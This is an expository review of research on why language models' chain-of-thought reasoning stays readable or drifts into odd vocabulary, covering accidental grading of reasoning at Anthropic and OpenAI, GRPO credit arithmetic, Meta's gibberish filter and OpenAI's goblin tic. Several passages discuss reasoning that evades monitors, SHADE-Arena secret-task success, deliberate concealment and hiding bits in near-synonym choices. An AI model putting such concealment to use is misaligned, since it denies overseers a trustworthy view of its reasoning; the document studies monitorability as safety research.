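These experiments don't refute the theorem, because a reward for readable reasoning is not a cap on KL divergence, and none of the models came close to a perfect score. But they show that developers can sometimes make reasoning much more informative with little or no tradeoff. The evidence is weakest for the problems that concern Sullivan and Koller most. On tasks that the model almost never solved at first, Yu and colleagues' additional reward still encouraged checkable steps, but it didn't reliably help the model solve the tasks.

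## Why do some reasoning models stay readable?

Many large reasoning models still reason in ordinary English after extensive outcome-based reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude models are the usual example. These models need explaining if language drifts whenever nothing rewards readability.

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the studies of o3's vocabulary, thinks some models stay readable because their developers put pressure on the reasoning during training, on purpose or by accident. The writers nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think a model whose reasoning is readable when reinforcement learning begins can stay readable, and that o3 is the exception. They argued about this online through 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI gradually disclosed more about how they had trained their models.

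### Is Claude the exception, or o3?

Schoen expects outcome-based reinforcement learning to give familiar words new meanings, as happened with "aggregator" and "Redwood" in o3, unless the developer acts to prevent it. Schoen does not claim that models will invent a language from scratch, or that o3's "disclaim disclaim illusions" loops are normal. On this view, Claude's reasoning looks suspiciously tidy. It even lacks the clipping that length penalties might produce, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining".

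nostalgebraist replies that o3 is the model that needs a special explanation. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other developers also reason in something close to ordinary English. Some are more capable than o3, and some probably had much more reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist compared R1 and o3 on the same chemistry question. R1 wrote "Perhaps I misread the name" and went back to the name of the compound. o3 wrote "Use bridging illusions".

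Schoen objects that nobody outside Google and xAI knows what those companies did to their models' reasoning, so Gemini and Grok aren't evidence for either side. DeepSeek did intervene, by training R1 on readable examples and rewarding it for keeping to one language. That leaves fewer examples of models staying readable without intervention than nostalgebraist's list suggests.

nostalgebraist's own explanation depends on what a model can already do when reinforcement learning begins. If its early samples are readable and often correct, training can simply make the successful ones more frequent, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model.

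1a3orn adds that developers largely set the style of a model's reasoning in mid-training, a stage between the base model and reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learns from selected text, often including the reasoning of older models. Developers probably repeat mid-training and reinforcement learning several times, so a model may inherit its style from several predecessors.

Inheritance could also explain why later models use some of o3's unusual words. METR published excerpts of reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that contain "marinade" and "illusions". 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI saved time by training these models on o3's reasoning. Alternatively, they may share a base model with o3, which would explain the resemblance even if they weren't trained on its reasoning.

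### What Anthropic disclosed

Claude is weaker evidence for the readable-start explanation than it seemed before Anthropic described its training. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that it had applied "some optimization pressure" to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. This pressure probably discouraged both models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Miscommunication inside the company came to light only when METR asked about the practice. Anthropic said it had moved away from such pressure in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

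nostalgebraist treated this change as a natural experiment. If only direct pressure had kept Claude readable, the newer models should have been harder to read than the older ones, and they weren't. Before reinforcement learning, the newer models had learned to imitate reasoning from older Claude models. nostalgebraist suggested that these examples had "inoculated" them against drift.

Schoen drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Because pressure had shaped the older models' reasoning, a model that imitated that reasoning was indirectly shaped by the pressure too. Anthropic described such a case in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Early in its training, Mythos Preview had learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

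The two explanations overlap almost completely here, because the old transcripts gave the new models a readable start and were also a product of earlier pressure. It is still disputed whether readable examples produced without such pressure, such as people's own worked solutions, would be as effective at keeping a model readable.

The April report also disclosed a technical error that makes the natural experiment less clean. The code that calculated rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

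It was not the only such error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), whose title abbreviates "chain of thought", describes an earlier one that exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes revised estimates that Anthropic published in August:

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning that Anthropic trained on |
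|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic trained on. thezvi treats all the new estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost every leak, and then found more.

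### From exposure to pressure

A grader with access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily reward or punish it. One reader of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued that the leaks could have had no effect on tasks like these, because a program that checks whether a task is complete doesn't evaluate the reasoning. But Anthropic acknowledges that preference models, neural networks trained to judge responses, were also given the reasoning in some cases. A preference model could easily give a lower score to a rollout whose reasoning includes a plan to cheat.

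*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests changing only the reasoning in finished rollouts to see whether the rewards change. Anthropic has not said how much the rewards depended on the reasoning.

Even where Claude's reasoning affected the reward, the incentives Anthropic describes seem to have discouraged harmful content rather than unusual wording. A model could satisfy them by never mentioning a plan to cheat, or by calling the grader an "aggregator" if the preference model doesn't recognize the term. The disclosures therefore show that Claude's reasoning was graded, but not that grading made it readable.

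Pressure on the content of reasoning can make it less useful to a monitor while leaving it fluent. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier Claude models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the leaks made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

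Training on the model's answers is a more likely reason for readable reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, guesses that this accidental training was not the main source of pressure. Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its answers and sometimes includes reasoning in an answer, so training that improves the answers can also change the reasoning, an effect known as spillover. Mythos Preview also occasionally writes thinking-like text for users, and Anthropic acknowledges that spillover could make its private reasoning more user-friendly.

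Spillover from training on answers would explain Claude's tidy reasoning better than a penalty for harmful thoughts would, because people and preference models favour clear answers. Nobody has published a measurement of how strong this spillover is in Claude. It is also hard to prevent, because training on answers can still teach the model to write for readers even if the developer hides the reasoning from every grader.

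Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's words still have their ordinary meanings. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did not get worse at solving them. If it had been using familiar words with private meanings, a paraphrase would probably have lost those meanings. But the test covered only mathematics, while the words whose meanings shifted in o3 were mostly about graders and oversight.

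### OpenAI's accident

OpenAI made a similar mistake, although it had tried to keep graders from seeing its models' reasoning. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, the language models that graded rollouts could read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI's staff discovered the problem when they built a system to search past training runs for it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account.

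OpenAI concluded that letting graders see the reasoning had probably done little harm. Graders that saw it gave much the same rewards as graders that didn't, and a score for how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking without the error, but it did so for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got the same score.

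The reviewer, who had seen an early draft and asked for more detail, considered this moderately strong evidence and estimated that it removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these tests to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowered its score each time. That would be 15 of every million rollouts in training, but over a long run the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in the monitorability score.

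The comparison of graders also could not rule out a small, widespread influence. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. If the whole training run had ten trillion tokens, which is only the reviewer's guess, a 1% effect on 1.5% of them would still involve 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI ran separate experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than its released models had, and the reasoning did not change much in the respects OpenAI measured. Rare admissions of bad intent might respond to training at a different rate.

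Redwood Research also warns against focusing on these accidents, because spillover and imitation of older models' outputs could easily matter more. Imitation also complicates the dispute about readability. Even if a developer truthfully reports that no grader ever saw a model's reasoning, the model could still have inherited a readable style from one whose reasoning was graded.

### Does readability have a price?

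If readable reasoning made models much less accurate, a developer whose best models were readable would probably have accepted that loss deliberately. Schoen cites a 2024 prover-verifier experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, in which training only for correctness made solutions harder to check, and making them legible sacrificed some accuracy. This is evidence for Schoen's position that can't be attributed to the peculiarities of o3's training, because the experiment predates reasoning models.

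However, a solution can become harder to check because it leaves out steps, even if every word keeps its usual meaning, so the result is better evidence of a loss of legibility than of semantic drift. The solutions were also written for a reader, rather than being the model's private working. The trade-off between legibility and accuracy may not be fixed, since Yu and colleagues' more recent reward for informative reasoning caused almost no loss of accuracy.

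nostalgebraist makes a related point about finished models. Readable models have overtaken o3, so strange language can't be a requirement for high capability. Schoen agrees, and says that a developer willing to optimize the reasoning for legibility can have both. The size of the price therefore matters for how tempted developers will be to let readability go, but it doesn't decide between the two explanations, because neither side thinks that a capable model has to be unreadable.

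### What would count against each side?

nostalgebraist's main complaint is that Schoen's view seems to fit any observation. If a model is hard to read, outcome-based training caused drift. If it is easy to read, the developer must have applied pressure that nobody outside can see. Schoen first cited measurements of illegible reasoning in R1 as evidence of drift. When nostalgebraist answered that R1 is normally quite readable, Schoen said that DeepSeek had taken steps to make it so.

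Those steps may have had little effect. The researcher Arun Jose scored R1-Zero at 4.59 for illegibility and R1 at 4.30, though nostalgebraist suspects that badly configured servers garbled some of R1's text. OpenAI's direct training on o3's reasoning is a bigger problem for Schoen's view, because the loops became much more common afterwards. If that training made o3 harder to read, it is risky to assume that many other models are easier to read because of training we don't know about.

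Schoen similarly complains that the other side can explain any unreadable model after the fact by citing a bad starting point or a fault in how a company set up its training, which outsiders also can't inspect. When GPT-5.3-Codex was found to use far more foreign words than its predecessors, nostalgebraist said this fitted an existing impression that OpenAI's models are prone to verbal tics, but admitted not having predicted it.

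Both complaints are fair, because each explanation depends on a part of the training history that companies mostly keep secret. Anthropic's disclosures weaken the case that Claude stayed readable without pressure, but they don't show that it would have become less readable without it. nostalgebraist accepts that the evidence may be too tangled to use, and says that if so, both sides should stop drawing conclusions from Claude and R1.

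Small models with a published training history are more informative, but their results are mixed. Without the language reward, DeepSeek's small version of R1 mixed languages more and more, even though it had learned from readable examples. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, worked explanations helped keep the reasoning informative. A readable start seems to help with some kinds of deterioration but doesn't prevent them all. Neither experiment tracked whether familiar words changed their meanings, which is the kind of drift Schoen expects.

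A larger version of these experiments could separate the two views. A developer would train a base model on examples of reasoning written by people, then run outcome-based reinforcement learning for a long time. No grader would see the reasoning, and the final answers would be bare numbers or programs, so there would be little chance of polished prose in the answers making the reasoning more readable. Schoen would expect words such as "scoreboard" to gradually acquire new senses anyway, whereas nostalgebraist and 1a3orn would expect the reasoning to stay mostly readable, perhaps with some added jargon. The examples would need to come from people because both sides would expect the odd vocabulary to persist in a model trained on o3's reasoning.

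1a3orn has also predicted that OpenAI will eventually get rid of o3's odd vocabulary because the company gains nothing from it. The outcome would be weak evidence unless OpenAI also published how it had trained its newer models, because Schoen has already said that cleaner reasoning in those models should make people suspect that the company trained the reasoning to look that way.

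## How can a verbal habit reinforce itself?

Strange language doesn't seem inevitable, since some models remain readable, but that doesn't explain why o3 uses "marinade" and "illusions" in particular. Reinforcement learning may make a model more likely to use almost any word that happens to appear in successful rollouts. The word would then appear in more successful rollouts, and training would make it more likely again.

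### How a stray word earns credit

R1's recipe for rating each rollout against the others for the same question is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). As a formula, the rating is:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − μ) / σ

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for rollout i, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation.

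Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that with right-or-wrong rewards, a rollout's rating depends only on whether it was right and on how many rollouts in its group were right and wrong, not on its text. A correct rollout gets the square root of wrong/right, and a wrong one gets minus the square root of right/wrong. If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets √(6/2), or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The ratings are the same if four of 16 are correct.

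*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that every token in a rollout, including filler, gets the same rating if training rewards only the final result and compares it with the group's average.

A rough way to estimate the push on a word is to add up the ratings of the rollouts that contain it. With two correct rollouts in eight, the sums look like this:

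| Rollouts that contain the word | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|
| Both correct ones and one wrong one | +2.89 |
| One correct one and three wrong ones | 0 |
| One correct one and five wrong ones | −1.15 |

The word in the second row gets no net reinforcement because one in four of the rollouts that contain it succeeded, the same rate as in the whole group. Training reinforces a word on balance only if the rollouts that contain it succeed more often than the group average.

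A useless word can gain by luck. If it appears in three of the eight rollouts at random, it has an 11% chance of being in both correct ones, for a total of +2.89. It has a 54% chance of being in exactly one of them (+0.58) and a 36% chance of being in neither (−1.73). The expected total is zero, so over many questions a useless word should gain about as much as it loses, unless it has some indirect link with success.

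A word's being more common on easy problems doesn't count as such a link. GRPO compares only attempts at the same question, so a word that appears in every attempt at an easy question gets no net reinforcement from that question.

### From a lucky word to a habit

Gains and losses that average out to zero across runs don't have to cancel in a single run, as Clark and colleagues' runs without penalties showed. A simplified example shows how rarely luck alone should turn an odd word into a habit. Suppose a model writes the word 0.1% of the time at a certain point in its reasoning, the word has no effect, and each round of training copies the successful rollouts. The word's share drifts by luck until it reaches either 0% or 100%. Since the average share over many runs stays at 0.1%, the share must reach 100% in one run out of a thousand. Any given odd word will probably disappear, but a model's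 vocabulary includes thousands of rare words, so it wouldn't be surprising if a few became habits.

An indirect link with success makes this much more likely. Suppose rollouts with the word succeed 1.1 times as often as rollouts without it. Each round then multiplies the odds of the word by 1.1. The share of rollouts with the word rises from 0.1% to 10.5% in the first 50 rounds, and to 93% in the next 50. The habit reinforces itself because each increase is proportional to how often the model already writes the word, at least until the word is common.

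1a3orn describes one way a verbal habit could become linked to good reasoning. During a long, difficult problem, a model happens to repeat a word just after some good reasoning. Training makes both the reasoning and the repetition more likely, so the next time the model reasons that way, it repeats a word again. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

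Caleb Biddulph similarly argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that reinforcement learning will often leave patterns in a model's reasoning that once coincided with high reward but serve no purpose. A length penalty should discourage such patterns, but some models are trained without one.

Even a very common habit can contribute little to accuracy. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try a different approach. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing the internal signal behind these interruptions roughly halved their frequency without changing accuracy in several families of models. The result doesn't show how the habit began, and the interruptions that remained might still improve accuracy.

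Some details of GRPO could make accidental habits more likely. For example, it gives the highest ratings to rare successes. A correct rollout gets +3.87 if it is the only correct one out of 16, compared with +1 if half of them are correct. A rare success might be a breakthrough or a lucky guess, but everything in a lucky rollout is reinforced just as strongly.

Lucky guesses may be fairly common. Wang, Basu and colleagues found that 24% of a standard set of about 7,400 maths problems have a whole-number answer between −10 and 10. On these problems, a model that guessed at random from this range would be right at least once in 54% of groups of 16 rollouts. They propose giving every correct rollout the same rating, however rare success was. This raised a very small model's average score on eight maths tests from 34.2% to 36.6%, but they didn't examine the model's language.

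The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its length, so the total penalty for a wrong rollout that loops for thousands of tokens is no larger than for a short wrong one. This could help loops like o3's persist, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about o3's training to show whether it used anything similar.

A more disputed idea involves the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that a proportional limit allows larger absolute increases for tokens that are already common. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%. Some researchers think this is why certain Qwen models got better at maths even when their rewards were random, but other findings conflict with that. If these researchers are right, training could strengthen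 existing habits that have no link to success.

Researchers are also trying to distribute credit within a rollout more selectively. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) keeps total credit the same but gives less weight to tokens that score high on a measure of sensitivity. A method like this might also reduce verbal habits, depending on how it weights stray words.

### Gibberish in Meta's Code World Model

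Meta saw training reinforce gibberish while developing its Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters. According to *CWM* (2025), gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes less common at the start of reinforcement learning. Later it can become more common again, when some rollouts containing gibberish succeed and training reinforces them.

Gibberish declines early because gibberish that derails a solution appears mostly in wrong rollouts, so training discourages it. The later rise might happen because training removes the most harmful gibberish first. Once the remaining gibberish appears in successful rollouts about as often as ordinary text does, training no longer discourages it, and it can spread by luck or through an indirect link.

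Meta saw the problem especially in software engineering tasks, where the model has up to 128 turns to fix a fault in a real program. It can read files, run commands and test its changes, so it may have time to recover after writing nonsense. It is rewarded only at the end, earning 1 for a fix that passes all the hidden tests, 0 for a failed fix that closely resembles the correct one, and −1 for any other failure. A failed rollout full of gibberish could therefore still get a positive rating if it earned 0 and most of the others earned −1.

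Meta's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the rollout. With two successes in eight and rewards of 1 and −1, each success would get +1.5 and each failure −0.5, so a word in one success and three failures would still get no net push. Meta also left out the KL penalty, having found it unnecessary, so nothing in the reward pulled the model back towards its earlier wording.

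To stop the gibberish, Meta rejected every rollout containing a token that was both rare and very improbable where it appeared. It counted a token as rare if its number was above 100,000 in a vocabulary of 128,256, where higher numbers generally mean rarer tokens. It counted a token as very improbable if the model gave it a probability below about one in 950,000, roughly a seventh of its probability if tokens were picked completely at random. Meta reports that this filter stopped any increase in gibberish and worked better than using probability and position alone.

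A filter like this probably wouldn't remove a habit as well established as o3's, because training has already made "marinade" too probable to be filtered out. Loops pose the same problem, since each repetition makes the next more probable. The filter works best on the first accidental uses, before training reinforces them.

This is the most direct report from a developer that outcome-based training can reinforce nonsense, but it is only a few sentences long, with no examples and no figures for how common the gibberish became. In the online discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, Schoen cites it as evidence that unreadable text appears by default in models unrelated to OpenAI's. nostalgebraist accepts that it shows training can reinforce gibberish but doubts that it explains why some companies' models are so much more readable than others.

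### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI has traced the source of another verbal habit, this one noticed in its models' answers rather than their reasoning. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes how the models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those words too. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

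The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

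The instructions partly explain this, since a model told to be a playful nerd might well mention goblins. To see what training had added, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

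OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, or whether it used GRPO. But under GRPO, even a tiny preference could matter, as with R1's language reward. If eight responses are equally good, and the two that mention goblins score 0.82 while the others score 0.80, the goblin responses each get an advantage of +1.73 and the others each get −0.58.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Without them, mentions started from a much lower level. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training. This is reasonable, though some other influence on both sets of responses could have produced the same pattern. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would be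 a cleaner test.

According to OpenAI, supervised fine-tuning can then create a feedback loop that strengthens such a habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some rewarded outputs happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often in later rollouts. OpenAI uses some of these rollouts as fine-tuning examples, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins.

Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs makes a habit more common only if the selected examples contain the habit more often than the rollouts as a whole, as they might if the same reward helps to choose them. If 10% of the rollouts mention goblins and a developer picks examples at random, about 10% of the examples will mention them too, and a model that imitates the examples well should stay near 10%. Fine-tuning can also spread the habit to new contexts, for instance if a developer removes the Nerdy instructions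 from the examples.

GPT-5.5 provides some evidence that the habit passed between models in this way. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

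OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. The instruction changes what the model writes in Codex but does not remove the learned habit.

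In the goblin case, a reward for style caused the habit. A program that checks maths answers does not similarly reward the word "marinade". The case is therefore good evidence that a habit can spread to new contexts and survive into later models, but it doesn't show that rewarding correct answers alone would have started it.

### Passing habits to the next model

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes one way a model can pass on its behaviour without anyone choosing this. A company runs the model on problems with checkable answers, keeps the answers or reasoning from successful attempts, and adds them to the training data for later models.

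*CWM* gives a detailed example. Early versions of Meta's model could hardly resolve any software issues because they kept making formatting errors. So Meta trained a version with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the original model on some of that version's best rollouts, then repeated the process. Over three main rounds, the share of issues that the fine-tuned model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, rose from 30% to 37% to 43%.

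Meta selected the rollouts partly by whether they passed all the hidden tests and avoided tool errors. It found that this selection reduced some bad habits that reinforcement learning hadn't eliminated, such as editing mistakes. A strange but harmless word wouldn't fail a test or cause an error, so a rollout containing one could easily be selected. Meta limited the build-up of such habits by discarding the old rollouts each time and restarting from the same earlier model.

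Verbal habits can also pass between different companies' models. Meta's fine-tuning data included two public collections of mathematical and programming reasoning that rely on DeepSeek's R1. A model trained on such data could pick up R1's phrases without going through R1's reinforcement learning.

Inheritance can also undermine the KL penalty, which discourages changes from the starting model. If that model has already learned to write "marinade" from its predecessor, the penalty would help preserve the word, just as it would help preserve ordinary English in a model without the habit.

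A new model doesn't have to keep its inherited style, though. After fine-tuning, Meta's model wrote long reasoning and improved slowly. When Meta changed the markers around the reasoning at the start of reinforcement learning, the responses became shorter and more varied, and the final results were much better. Meta thinks the new markers let the model use the reasoning it had learned without being restricted to it. Meta didn't report on the model's vocabulary, so it's unknown whether this also removes particular words.

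### Did GPT-5 inherit o3's words?

METR's excerpts from GPT-5's reasoning contain "overshadow", "marinade" and "illusions". This fits 1a3orn's guess that OpenAI trained GPT-5 and its immediate successors on o3's reasoning.

The best evidence for inheritance is that both models use the word "marinade". If such habits start by luck, two separate training runs should usually produce different ones, and are very unlikely to produce the same unusual word. GPT-5 may also share o3's habit of using "Redwood" in a broad sense, since it named Redwood as the source of METR's test, but it could have just guessed wrong.

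A shared base model is a weaker explanation on its own. It could make both models more likely to use certain words, but Clark and colleagues' runs started from the same model and still developed opposite preferences. Words such as "watchers" and "aggregator" also became common in o3 only during its training, so the habit probably wasn't already present in its base model. Nobody has published figures on how often "marinade" appeared during training.

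OpenAI might instead have continued training o3 itself and released the result as GPT-5. The habits would then have survived without a new model imitating o3's reasoning. Or some part of OpenAI's training may consistently favour these words, as the Nerdy reward favoured mentions of goblins. Each new model could then develop the habits again without inheriting them. The excerpts don't show which of these explanations is correct.

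One objection to inheritance through training data is that OpenAI could have filtered out the strange reasoning first. 1a3orn guesses that the company filtered it lightly and was wary of doing more. Another participant in the discussion suggests that nearly all of o3's reasoning may have contained some odd language, leaving no clean set to choose from. This is plausible given how common the words were, but OpenAI hasn't said what it did.

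GPT-5 also seems to have picked up habits of its own. In METR's excerpts, it sometimes writes a pair of quotation marks where a word should be, which readers hadn't seen in o3. It also writes long rows of dots, and one reader counted exactly 16 in nearly every block. Some of the strange text must therefore have another source, such as GPT-5's own reinforcement learning.

The inherited words may be disappearing. Two published examples of GPT-5.2's reasoning contain none of o3's odd vocabulary, though they resemble o3's reasoning in other ways. Two examples are far too few to show a trend. OpenAI could largely settle where the words came from by searching GPT-5's fine-tuning data for "marinade", as it searched GPT-5.5's for "goblin". If the word were common there, especially in reasoning that o3 wrote, imitation would be the obvious explanation.

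## Do the strange words do any work?

A strange word can persist through training, and even pass to later models, without helping any of them reach an answer. It can also start as an accident and become useful later. A direct way to test whether the odd words help is to remove them and see whether the model does worse. In 2025, 1a3orn listed six possible causes of strange reasoning and the evidence that would support each. For some causes, that evidence includes how removing the words should affect the model.

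### Six explanations

Safety researchers have paid most attention to the idea that the odd words belong to a new, more efficient language in which a model can reason better than in English. The words could instead be useless by-products that training reinforced because they happened to appear in successful rollouts.

The strange words might also help a model stop repeating itself. When a model has tried the same approach several times, those recent attempts make another similar one more likely. A few hundred tokens of nonsense would put some distance between them and what the model writes next. 1a3orn compares this to going for a walk when stuck on a problem. One of o3's loops ended with "Ok I'm going insane" and a proposal to step back, which fits this idea.

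The model may also use odd words deliberately, to hide its reasoning from human readers. Or its language may drift at random. Lastly, the model may have learned separate routines that conflict when one question triggers both, and the odd words may result from that conflict.

1a3orn makes predictions about removal for the first three explanations in this table. The other three predictions follow from what the explanations claim.

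| Explanation | Effect of deleting the odd words | Other evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Large loss of accuracy | Word frequencies follow the same pattern as in human languages |
| Useless by-products | Little or no loss | The words have little influence on the model's later processing |
| Clearing the context | Some loss, or less variety between attempts | The words come in long blocks, and are rarer in models that can use tools |
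| Deliberate concealment | Loss, because the words carry real reasoning | The words are more common when people may be checking for misbehaviour |
| Random drift | Same loss as from deleting the ordinary words they replaced | Rewarding ordinary language costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting routines | No loss, and possibly a gain | The words appear on unusual questions and don't increase much during training |

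A model can lose variety without its average accuracy falling. Suppose a model always sticks with its first approach, so it solves half of a set of problems every time and never solves the rest. If it varied its approach, it might have a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Its average accuracy would be 50% either way, but over eight attempts it would solve nearly every problem at least once if it varied its approach, and still only half if it didn't.

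Deleting the strange words also can't distinguish a more efficient language from random drift or concealment, because the words have meaning in all three cases. Translating the reasoning into plain English would help. A good translation would work just as well if the language had only drifted, but should lead to less accurate answers or be much longer if the new language were better.

Some of these explanations already look weak for o3. "Marinade" is slightly more common on science questions than in alignment tests, which counts against concealment. It also counts against conflicting routines, because standard science questions aren't unusual. So does the fact that o3's new uses of words such as "aggregator" became more common as training went on. Clearing the context fits o3's loops but not the gibberish Meta reported, which was worst in software tasks where the model had plenty of tools.

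In *the unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn gives a more general reason to doubt the idea of a more efficient language. People who solve hard problems often invent notation, as they did for calculus, but they don't invent whole languages. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, hasn't featured in any important scientific discovery. One reader replied that people have to make themselves understood to others, but a model writing for itself doesn't.

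Another reader of 1a3orn's work pointed out that a private code wouldn't need odd words. A model that chooses among eight near-synonyms for a "firm" plan could pass 3 bits of information to its later reasoning without anyone noticing. 1a3orn answered that a "robust" plan and a "reasonable" one already mean different things in English, so a model has little reason to build a second code on top of those meanings.

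Different explanations can also apply to the same word at different times. A word might begin as a by-product, spread because it helps clear the context, and later acquire a meaning.

Arun Jose suggests that the odd words may help a model slightly by giving it more computation, whatever the words are. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and it may do some of its work on the problem during those passes. In a comment on 1a3orn's essay, Jose expected that removing the odd words would make performance worse, "though not much worse". If Jose is right, replacing every "marinade" with a full stop should do less harm than deleting it.

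### Cutting the reasoning where it turns strange

Jose tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), using GPT-4o to grade how illegible their chains of thought were. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Within a family of models trained the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and harder questions produced stranger reasoning.

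Jose then cut off chains of thought once they reached a threshold of illegibility and had the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, and Jose took this as a sign that the illegible portions contribute to performance.

The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that has to answer halfway through a problem will do worse even if the missing half was gibberish followed by a clean solution. It should be compared with the drop from cutting off readable reasoning at the same point.

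Another analysis in the study avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty. Jose generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible chains of thought led to correct answers more often. Overall, there was very little correlation between legibility and accuracy. On many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility, though with 100 questions some would show a pattern by chance.

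The strange text may have an effect even if the correlation is weak. If a model writes gibberish mainly when it is stuck, and the gibberish helps it get unstuck, the two tendencies could cancel out.

### The same questions on another server

nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and thought Jose's examples looked wrong. One of them begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern". To nostalgebraist this looked like a fault in the computers running the model, because the words seem to come from all over the vocabulary. o3, by contrast, returns to the same few words.

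Jose had accessed R1 through OpenRouter, where the companies that host models can set them up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code. The rerun used the first 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, without the multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o again graded the reasoning. The main change was the host, from Targon to Novita.

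| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Samples scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

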